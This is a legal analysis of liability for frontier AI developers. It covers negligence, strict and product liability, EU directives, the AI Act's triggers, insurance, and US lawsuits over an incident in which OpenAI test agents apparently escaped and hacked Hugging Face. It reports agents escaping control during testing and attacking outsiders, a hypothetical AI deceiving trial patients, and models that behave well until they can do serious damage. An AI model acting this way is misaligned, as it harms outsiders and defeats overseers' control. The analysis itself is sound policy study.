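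A victim who shows that cheap monitors would have prevented the Hugging Face attack has a good claim in negligence. But the same evidence weakens a strict liability claim based on abnormally dangerous activity, because it suggests that ordinary care could have made the test fairly safe. Strict liability is easier to justify for experiments that remain dangerous even when a laboratory takes all reasonable care.

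### Product liability needs a product

Product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute defective products. A product can be defective because it was made incorrectly, for example with a cracked part, because its design makes every copy unsafe, or because it lacks a necessary warning. Bystanders can usually sue as well as buyers. People often call this liability strict, but courts in many states judge designs and warnings by tests that resemble negligence.

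The law is unsettled on whether an AI model is a product. Van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often hold that software is not a product unless it is part of a physical one. Courts in some states may still decide otherwise for AI.

Even then, the doctrine would apply only to the released model. Nothing the developer had sold or distributed injured the supplier whose records an internal agent deleted, or the hospital that thieves attacked with an unreleased model. The Hugging Face attack is slightly less clear, because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. But customers could not get the unprotected version that OpenAI tested.

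| | Negligence | Abnormally dangerous activity | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | Available if the developer was careless | Unlikely after release | Possible if the court treats the model as a product |
| Internal model damages an outsider | Available if the developer was careless | Possible for unusually dangerous uses | Not available |
| Evaluation reaches a real system | Available if the developer was careless | Most plausible here, but untested | Not available |
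| Stolen weights | Available if security was careless and theft foreseeable | Doubtful | Not available |
| Needs a product on the market? | No | No | Yes |

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Legal scholars writing about AI have mostly been hostile to negligence liability. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, defended it in 2026 as the main basis for liability in frontier AI. He argued that only negligence is broad enough to cover the important ways a developer might cause serious harm, including internal deployment, weak security for model weights, and open-source release.

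He also mentioned giving a properly working model to the wrong person. Suppose a developer gives special access to a customer who has already threatened to attack a power company, and the customer uses the model to carry out the attack. The model worked as its designers intended, so there may be no defect on which to base a product liability claim. Negligence can still apply, because the developer was careless in choosing the customer.

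Ramakrishnan's other main argument is that negligence takes account of benefits to people outside the company. Suppose an experiment earns a firm $30 million after the cost of care and leaves $50 million in expected harm to strangers, but its published findings are worth $60 million to others. Society gains a net $40 million. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $20 million and cancel the experiment. Under negligence, a careful firm would not be liable, so it would go ahead, though it would also do so if nobody else benefited.

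He proposed that courts make two changes. The first is to widen the duty of care so that victims can recover financial or emotional losses when a model does something that would be a serious legal wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit. This could remove the obstacle that Hugging Face would face because of its type of loss. The second is to apply a malfunction doctrine, which many courts already use for products, so that a victim of such behaviour could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless.

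Ramakrishnan's argument about coverage is convincing, since the other doctrines leave clear gaps. But a right to sue for negligence does little for a victim who cannot prove carelessness, and the evidence is usually inside the laboratory. The malfunction doctrine would help a great deal with this, but it would also bring negligence closer to strict liability, because a developer would often have to defend itself before a jury when its agents committed something like a crime. Ramakrishnan thought liability had faults that no change in doctrine could fix, and he also called for regulation.

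### The argument for strict liability

Strict liability is attractive mainly because courts would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care, on which the field has no agreement. A court would still need to find that the developer's agents caused the harm, but it would not have to decide whether 2026 was too early to expect developers to use a particular monitor. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought strict liability might be especially useful where courts find negligence hard to judge or victims cannot get the evidence.

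The choice of liability rule also affects what a company records. Under negligence, a document describing a risk can later help to prove that the company knew about it, so a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write the risk down. Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it knew, so it has more reason to find the danger early.

There is also a fairness argument for liability. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's test and could not have refused to take part. If a test is worth running despite some remaining danger, the company that chose to run it can treat paying for the occasional accident as one of its costs.

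The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful research, as in the example with $60 million of benefits to others. Like the argument for safe harbours, this objection is stronger for a university group that gives its findings away than for a frontier laboratory, which keeps more of the gains and can more easily pay for the harm.

It therefore seems reasonable to limit strict liability to frontier developers that deliberately remove protections to test dangerous capabilities, and to apply negligence to most other research. Legislatures would have to define those tests carefully. A loose definition could cover harmless university work, while a very technical one would encourage companies to redesign their tests just enough to fall outside it.

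### Product liability in the European Union

The EU has chosen strict liability for products but not for research. Its new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

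A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. These rules are a large improvement for someone hurt by a released AI product who has no access to its developer's records.

The directive would do little for the victim of a research accident. A manufacturer is not liable if it shows that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means using it commercially in the EU for the first time, before it has been placed on the market. A laboratory that used an unreleased model in its business there might meet this definition, so the directive may cover some internal deployment. It probably does not cover experiments or stolen research models.

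Companies cannot claim under the directive, because it compensates only natural persons. It also excludes damage to property or data that people use only for work. Even if OpenAI had released the research model in Europe, Hugging Face could not have recovered its losses under these rules.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it completed the withdrawal that October. A company harmed by an escaped experiment in Europe therefore has to rely on national fault-based law, without the directive's help in proving its claim.

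### LASST v. OpenAI and the autonomy defence

In the autumn of 2026, plaintiffs began asking American courts to restrict AI research. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face was not a party and had not sued separately. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that no earlier public lawsuit seems to have tried to hold an AI developer liable for damage caused by its own rogue agents.

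LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. The owner of a hacked computer can sue directly under that law, but LASST owns none of the computers involved, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST does not rely on negligence, strict liability for dangerous activity or product liability.

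To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST argues that it qualifies because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the claim has some support. OpenAI may still argue that LASST chose to spend that money.

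LASST wants an order barring OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation, but does not ask for damages. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. OpenAI called the incident serious but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

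Much may depend on the word "knowingly". LASST claims that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's systems, and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided finding out. A court would be taking a new step if it treated what a program knew as what its developer knew. There is some evidence that staff missed warnings, but those who misread an alert were not necessarily avoiding the truth. A negligence claim would fit those facts better, if a victim such as Hugging Face brought it.

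Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law applies whether or not the system has been released, so OpenAI cannot use this defence for its internal models and experiments either.

AB 316 does not make developers strictly liable. A company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could not deny responsibility on the grounds that the agents chose the target themselves, but it could still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected them to. These arguments are similar, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

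### California's public nuisance suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also claimed that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires a product to be on the market.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mostly about choices made during research. He alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored or missed signs of escape, and misled the public by describing its tests as closely controlled. He argues that the attack was therefore "entirely foreseeable". He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.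 Not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders.

To prove the nuisance claim, the state argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This resembles the comparison in the Hand formula, but the state can make it on behalf of everyone at risk instead of one victim. Courts have disagreed about how broadly public nuisance applies. A California appeals court accepted a nuisance claim against lead paint makers in 2017, while Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

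According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack as a violation by both defendants, they would total about $3.5 million. Both sums are far below the precaution's $20 million cost, so the penalties alone would not have made it worth taking.

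The injunction California is seeking could matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reported that the state wants to make OpenAI use monitoring systems and secure test environments. Such an order would work like a rule set in advance, except that a judge would write it and it would apply only to OpenAI.

That is also the company's main public objection. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem that every major laboratory has found, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* reported. He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that followed the attack. Those steps could help OpenAI argue that an injunction is no longer needed, but they do not rebut the claim that it was careless in July. As of mid-November, no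 court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law or created a nuisance.

### Florida's motion to stop new models

Florida's case concerns a released product, ChatGPT. In June 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, after prosecutors read ChatGPT conversations linked to the man accused of a shooting at Florida State University. The claims include negligence, design defect, failure to warn, public nuisance and deceptive trade practices. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*.

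On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* lists six requests. One extends beyond ChatGPT and would forbid OpenAI to develop any AI model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. The other five concern matters such as children's use of ChatGPT, data collection and claims about its reliability.

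Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's warnings about the danger of its work. He described the company's calls for regulation as a request for government to "tie them to the mast". But a company can ask legislators for rules that bind every laboratory without consenting to an order against it alone. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted policies for the entire industry.

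The motion relies on Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a clear legal right to an injunction, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win on the merits. But an injunction under the act is effective "throughout the state", and OpenAI is based in California. Tom's Hardware doubted, in *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, that the order could control development outside Florida. The request also fits the original claims poorly, because a design defect in a chatbot does not obviously justify supervising every future training run.

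The court had apparently not decided the motion by late October, when Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described it without mentioning a ruling. If the motion succeeded, it would create something like a licence for one company, but no statute would define what the third party should check or when it should approve a model.

On 12 November, four non-profit groups went further and sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the groups rely on past cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own statements about catastrophic risk. Like LASST, they are suing under the Unfair Competition Law and say they had to divert resources from other work, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5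 tech giants*.

Suing five companies partly answers the objection about singling out OpenAI, but such a suit is harder to win. The plaintiffs would have to justify stopping all new models, including harmless ones, at every defendant, based on incidents that involved particular tests and failures. A court that found some of the conduct unlawful would be more likely to order better isolation or monitoring than to stop development.

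## Why liability fails for the largest risks, and proposed repairs

The plaintiffs in the California and Florida lawsuits are asking judges to prevent disasters that have not happened. Courts award damages only after a harm, and a company that causes a large enough disaster cannot pay them. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that damages can still control such risks if courts make developers pay for the disasters they risked as well as the harm they did. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis for liability, thinks that no version of tort law can manage those risks alone.

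### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Nobody could sue over human extinction, and a lesser disaster might still stop the courts from working. Weil explained in an interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), that even with working courts, damages for an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy.

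Weil's remedy is a new use for punitive damages, which American courts can add to compensation when a defendant has behaved outrageously. When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would estimate the uninsurable risk the developer took and charge for that too. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit patients for a drug trial and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. A court can compensate them in the usual way, but the system deceived people when neither its developer nor its user wanted it to, and a more capable system with the same flaw might do far more damage.

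Suppose that using a system creates a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion harm, for an expected harm of $100 million. A developer with $3 billion would lose everything in the disaster, but its expected loss is only $30,000. Suppose the system also has a 1% chance of causing a smaller, related accident that a court can handle. To make the developer expect to pay the full $100 million, the court would have to add $10 billion to the compensation after each such accident, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

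The added award is this small only because the accident is 1,000 times as likely as the disaster. If the accident's chance were 1 in 10,000, or ten times the disaster's, the award would have to be $1 trillion. Weil uses the same two ratios. If there are 1,000 "warning shots" for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, punitive damages are unlikely to make developers reduce the most extreme risks.

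Weil would also adjust the award according to how much preventing the accident would have reduced the larger risk. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he accepted that developers might otherwise prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. The adjustment helps if a court can tell whether a developer fixed a flaw or only hid it. It doesn't help with a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage, because that system causes no small accidents for which a court could award damages.

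### Whether courts could set the award and firms could pay it

A jury would usually decide the amount of damages after hearing rival experts. It would have to judge only what this developer should have thought about this system, not the chance that AI in general will cause a catastrophe, and the accident would be part of the evidence. Weil told Filan that juries need not be precise as long as they are not biased in one direction, because what matters is how much a developer expects to pay when it takes the risk.

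This is less reassuring when the errors are large. Suppose half of all juries put the chance of the $10 trillion harm at 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high, and half put it at 1 in 1 million, which is ten times too low. The first group would award $100 billion and the second $1 billion. A developer with $10 billion could pay only a tenth of the larger award, so the high estimates would not make up for the low ones, and it would pay $5.5 billion on average, about half the correct amount.

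Current law would also have to change. American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far the award may exceed compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the related accident did $50 million of damage, a $10 billion award would be 200 times the compensation. A legislature could drop the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit, so judges would have to accept the risk to everyone else as a proper basis for the award.

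The developer with $3 billion in the example still could not pay the $10 billion. A precaution that halved both risks would prevent $50 million in expected catastrophic harm but save this developer only $15 million in expected punitive damages. Weil's method can reduce damages that no developer could pay to an amount that the richest developers could, as long as smaller accidents are common enough.

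Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of bankruptcy is a reason to prefer negligence to the strict liability that Weil wants, because a careful developer may owe nothing under negligence. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety regimes. The table shows the costs, assuming that the developer counts only its own money and that a court applying negligence would excuse it only if it chose the comprehensive regime.

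| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

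The developer chooses the basic regime under both rules. Negligence gives it a reason to do more, as Ramakrishnan argued, but escaping liability is worth only $50 million to the developer, and the comprehensive regime costs $190 million more than the basic one. If the court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer would choose that, because it would spend $50 million and owe nothing. A court may therefore get a developer with this little money to take more precautions by setting a lower standard of care.

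Liability may also make a developer more reckless after a disaster, which Ramakrishnan calls a gamble for resurrection. Suppose a developer with $3 billion expects to lose a $5 billion lawsuit. It could rush out a new model with a 20% chance of earning $4 billion and an 80% chance of losing $2 billion. The gamble loses $800 million on average, but the owners will lose everything if they do nothing, so a 20% chance of keeping $2 billion is attractive. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer in financial trouble would race even faster toward superhuman AI.

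### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to buy insurance before they do dangerous work, so that money is available for victims. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by Weil on a framework that combines this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages. The required coverage would increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

Whether insurance also makes a developer careful depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of cover against an accident with a 1% chance. If the insurer can see that a $20 million precaution halves the risk, a fair premium falls from $100 million to $50 million, and the developer takes the precaution. If the insurer can't tell and charges $100 million either way, the developer saves nothing by being careful and has less reason to take care than if it had no insurance.

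Insurers normally set premiums from past claims, and accidents with escaped AI agents have so far produced very few. Weil acknowledged that regulators would need estimates of the most harm a system was likely to cause, and that insurers would depend on similar evaluations to decide what to cover and what to charge. Many customers can also use the same faulty model, so losses might come all at once. An insurer counts on most of its clients not claiming in the same year.

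Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, though his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. Filan calculated that $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths at the value US regulators put on a life, and Weil agreed with the order of magnitude. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers prove that they could buy more coverage. If a developer could insure itself for $100 billion, ordinary compensation would deal with harms up to that amount, and courts would count only larger harms when setting punitive damages. Some states, including California, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so developers there would still have to pay those awards from their own assets.

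Compulsory insurance would stop any project that no insurer would cover, so it would work like a licence that private companies could refuse. But an insurer that never pays more than $10 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident would cost $20 billion or $10 trillion. It might refuse to cover a system that is likely to cause moderate damage and accept one with a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

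The Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, combines insurance with a cap on liability for the US nuclear industry. Each reactor operator buys a first layer of insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute to a pool, up to a fixed limit on the industry's liability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the system helps victims recover money quickly but does not limit the damage an accident can do.

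Suppose five frontier developers each had $2 billion of insurance and promised up to $4 billion to a shared pool. If one of them caused a $20 billion accident, its insurer would pay $2 billion and each of the five would contribute $3.6 billion. The other four would pay a total of $14.4 billion for an accident they did not cause, which gives developers a good reason to watch one another. But the developer responsible would pay less than it would have alone, and competitors may be unwilling to open their laboratories to one another. Insurance and the pool together could pay at most $22 billion for a single accident, or 0.22% of a $10 trillion harm.

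Weil rejects a liability cap for AI because a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. He also notes that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, while nobody can yet write equivalent rules for AI. Kierans and colleagues see the cap as a possible reward for developers that adopt rigorous safety standards, with a federal body to certify them. This would be another safe harbour, and it would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest accidents unless the certifier was strict.

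Some evidence suggests that insurers pay attention to safety. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how they govern themselves, not just by whether they meet the regulations. AI would be harder to inspect. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and listed common objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology, including that AI has many uses, is hard to detect, develops quickly and unpredictably, and poses risks that people dispute. Hatz still found the analogy useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Private insurance for catastrophes may be one such policy, at least until insurers can measure the risks they are covering.

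### Proving who caused the harm

Even a developer that could pay in full may escape liability if the victim cannot prove causation. In most civil cases, the victim has to show that the defendant's carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. In the running example, a $20 million precaution halves the chance of a $10 billion accident. If the developer skips the precaution and an accident happens, there is a 50% chance that the precaution would have prevented it, but the victim has to show a probability above 50%. Without better evidence, every victim would lose, and the developer could skip the precaution without paying damages.

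Proportional liability would fix this by making the developer pay for the share of the harm that its carelessness probably caused, here $5 billion. With a 1% chance of an accident, the developer would expect to pay $50 million, which equals the expected harm that the precaution prevents. But the court would have to know how much the precaution lowered the risk, and nobody knows that for most AI experiments.

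A developer's logs may show much more precisely what went wrong. Courts can order a defendant to hand over the logs, but the victim then needs an expert to explain them. Ramakrishnan expects such experts to be hard to find. Many independent testers of frontier models used to work for the laboratories, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to continue testing. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

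His malfunction doctrine would let a victim reach the jury without expert testimony that the developer was careless. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. But the victim would still have to show that the developer's model caused the injury. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey write that some scholars have been unable to solve the problem of seeing what an AI system did and how.

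Several companies may also have contributed to the harm. Filan asked Weil about a model that one company trains, another adapts and a third sells. A victim could sue all three. Suppose the harm is $100 million, the jury assigns 20% of the fault to the company that trained the model, and the other two are bankrupt. The victim could collect the whole $100 million from that company in states with joint and several liability, but only $20 million in states where each defendant pays only its own share. Joint and several liability is better for victims, but it may make a rich developer pay mostly for other companies' carelessness.

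*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design. The bill would make a model's developer liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it. The victim would not have to identify a precaution that the developer had missed, but would still have to trace the harm to a particular system.

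Stolen models raise a similar problem. Nuclear operators whose security was inadequate remain liable for harm that third parties cause, and Kierans and colleagues want AI companies to be comparably liable. That would help the hospital in the earlier example if it could find out whose model the thieves had used.

Some contributions to risk are too indirect for any of these repairs to work. Weil gives the example of Meta's release of Llama 3.1, which plausibly helped other developers catch up with the leading laboratories. If those laboratories then rushed out a careless product that hurt someone, the victim could not realistically sue Meta. Much published research could increase risk in this way, and making its authors liable would discourage a lot of harmless work.

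### Whether liability discourages the search for danger

A developer that tests for a danger may produce evidence that a victim can later use against it. According to Ramakrishnan, this evidence can help show that the company's product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which may lead to punitive damages. The company therefore has a reason not to test, and not to investigate further or tell anyone if it finds something worrying. Fear of bad publicity already discourages testing, further investigation and disclosure, and the prospect of a lawsuit discourages them more.

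Makers of other dangerous products face this pressure too, but regulators often require them to test and disclose. Ramakrishnan argues that frontier developers have had no comparable supervision, even though the public relies on them to discover risks that few others have the expertise or access to study. The new state laws require some disclosure but leave developers to decide how thoroughly to investigate.

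Strict liability reduces this problem but does not remove it. Evidence of bad behaviour can still bring punitive damages or make a jury more generous, and a careful company can no longer use its testing as a defence. Weil's proposal could make the problem worse, because an internal memo estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be very useful to a victim seeking a $10 billion award.

The July incident is mixed evidence on whether the threat of lawsuits discourages disclosure. OpenAI published detailed reports and let METR investigate, although it must have expected lawsuits. But it did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. Several of the later lawsuits relied on AI companies' public statements about their own risks, so other developers may say less.

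However, negligence also covers what a company should have known, so ignorance is not a reliable defence. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), which Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A laboratory could likewise be negligent because it ran a dangerous experiment without first looking for obvious problems. The victim would still have to show what a reasonable investigation would have found, which is difficult if nobody carried one out.

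Suppose a developer suspects a fault that would create a 1% chance of a $3 billion accident and would cost $20 million to fix. If it investigates and finds the fault, it must fix it or face almost certain liability if the accident happens. If it doesn't investigate, and victims would have a 50% chance of proving that it should have, its expected liability is $15 million, which is $5 million less than the cost of the fix. Doubling the damages for failing to investigate would raise the expected liability to $30 million and make investigating cheaper. But doubling has its full effect only if the developer could pay $6 billion in damages.

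Ramakrishnan suggested that legislatures consider extra damages of this kind for developers that fail to discover or disclose a harm, and for those that do not hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had not arranged independent checks could be personally liable. They could not pay for the catastrophe either, but the risk of losing their own money might influence them when the company has nothing left to lose. That risk might also make careful people unwilling to take the job.

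Records can help a careful company defend itself. When the family of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, the company cited in its defence the tests it had run before releasing the model. Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces the liability of responsible developers, and that strict record-keeping in aviation software has not stifled innovation. This argument works for a developer that acts on what it finds, but one that finds a danger and does nothing would still be better off in court without the record.

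A legislature can also protect disclosures. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of lawsuits for damages, although lawyers may use its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of what went wrong and its report to a regulator, while leaving victims access to the logs, which are the evidence they most need.

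Ramakrishnan also wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that the investigations are done well. Such rules can also fail. Kierans and colleagues cite a study by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, hidden behind formal compliance. So an outside investigator would have to run tests, not just confirm that the developer had filed a report.

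The replies weaken Ramakrishnan's argument most for familiar dangers, because a court can compare a developer with others that tested for them. They weaken it much less for dangers that nobody has studied, because a victim would struggle to prove that the developer should have looked for them, and a developer that did look might only create evidence against itself.

### Liability when people disagree about the risk

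Weil prefers liability partly because it can work while people still disagree about how dangerous AI is. He made this argument in *The Case for AI Liability*, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, where he is a senior fellow. Strict rules impose costs before anyone knows whether the rules are necessary, so legislators need some agreement about the risk before passing them. Without that agreement, they may pass rules that are far too weak or far too strict. Under liability, a developer that believes its system is safe can go ahead, but it pays if it is wrong. The developer also has a reason to look for risks that no regulator has listed.

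This argument is convincing for harms that developers can pay for and victims can trace. A developer that dismisses such a risk loses money when accidents happen, and nobody has to settle the debate about the risk first. The argument is less convincing for the largest risks, because Weil's punitive damages depend on an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Experts would disagree about that estimate before a jury, as they do before legislators. The jury would at least have a real accident to examine, which legislators may not have when they write a rule.

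Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, objected to the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ramakrishnan, one of those colleagues, has since become more doubtful about relying on liability. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought they were emerging and that rules set in advance were urgently needed.

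Weil does not object to such rules if they leave the right to sue intact. He also accepts that, if warning shots turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to consider approving AI systems in advance, as they do with drugs. But governments would have to make that judgment before a catastrophe happened, and experts also disagree about how likely warning shots are.

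## Where legal duties begin

A law meant to prevent a catastrophe has to apply before one happens, and legislators have to decide how early. The event that brings a duty into force is its trigger. If the trigger is release, a developer can train a dangerous model, test it and use it internally for a year without having any duties under that law. An earlier trigger would apply the same duty to the research. Negligence law covers careless harm at any stage, but it doesn't specify beforehand what developers must do.

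### Four possible triggers

The earliest trigger is the start of a training run. A law can require the developer to have security measures and a written plan ready before the run begins. Developers know when they start a large run, so the trigger is easy to apply. But nobody knows then what the model will be able to do, so some precautions may turn out to be unnecessary.

A duty can also begin when a model reaches a certain level of computing or capability. Computing is easy to count and to predict. Suppose a run will use 5 × 10²⁶ operations spread evenly over 100 days. After two days, it passes 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. After 20 days, it passes 10²⁶, the threshold in the three American state laws. If a law applied only once the run had passed the threshold, its duties would begin in the middle of training. California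 avoids this by treating a company as a frontier developer once it has begun to train a model of that size.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe training compute as an imperfect proxy for capability. A trigger based on capability is more directly related to the danger, but it depends on tests, which may come late or miss something. Astra already existed when OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model.

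Internal deployment, the third possible trigger, covers models that the public may never see. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites a May 2026 METR report, which estimated that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. This trigger is hard to apply because testing and use can overlap, as when an engineer tries a new coding agent on the company's real software.

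Release comes last. It is the easiest event for outsiders to see, and most product law starts there.

### Market access and research in the EU AI Act

The AI Act grew out of EU product safety law, so the main triggers for its duties involve supplying a product. The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines "placing on the market" as making an AI system or general-purpose model available on the Union market for the first time. The supply must be part of a commercial activity but can be free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to whoever will use it or for the provider's own use in the Union. This second trigger applies only to systems, which combine a model with other components such as tools and an interface.

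One of the Act's two research exemptions, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models developed and put into service only for scientific research and development. A laboratory can keep relying on this exemption while it uses the model, as long as science remains the only purpose.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model from the Act until the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion covers commercial as well as scientific work. According to the copy of the Act published by DATUREX, a data protection firm, other EU law still applies to the research, and testing in real-world conditions is not excluded.

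The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of Article 2 in July 2026 but left both exemptions unchanged. Their scope is still unclear in practice. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, stakeholders have asked the Commission for more detailed guidance on them.

### Whether the Act covers internal deployment

Neither exemption mentions a company that uses its own unreleased model for ordinary work. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers such use, but he argues that it generally does.

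His best argument comes from the words "for own use" in the definition of putting into service. A developer that gives its staff in the Union access to an internal system has supplied that system for its own use there. The Act's definition of an AI system does not require outside customers. The Act also covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning anyone who uses a system under their own authority, so it could apply to the European staff of an American laboratory. It also covers a system outside the Union if people in the Union use its output, such as an agent in California whose research the company's engineers use in Paris.

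Pistillo also considers, but doubts, a broad reading of "placing on the market" that would cover internal use. In its favor, other EU product rules treat supply for a company's own business as commercial activity, and the Commission's guidelines include internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. But he thinks this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the words and removes most of the difference between the two triggers.

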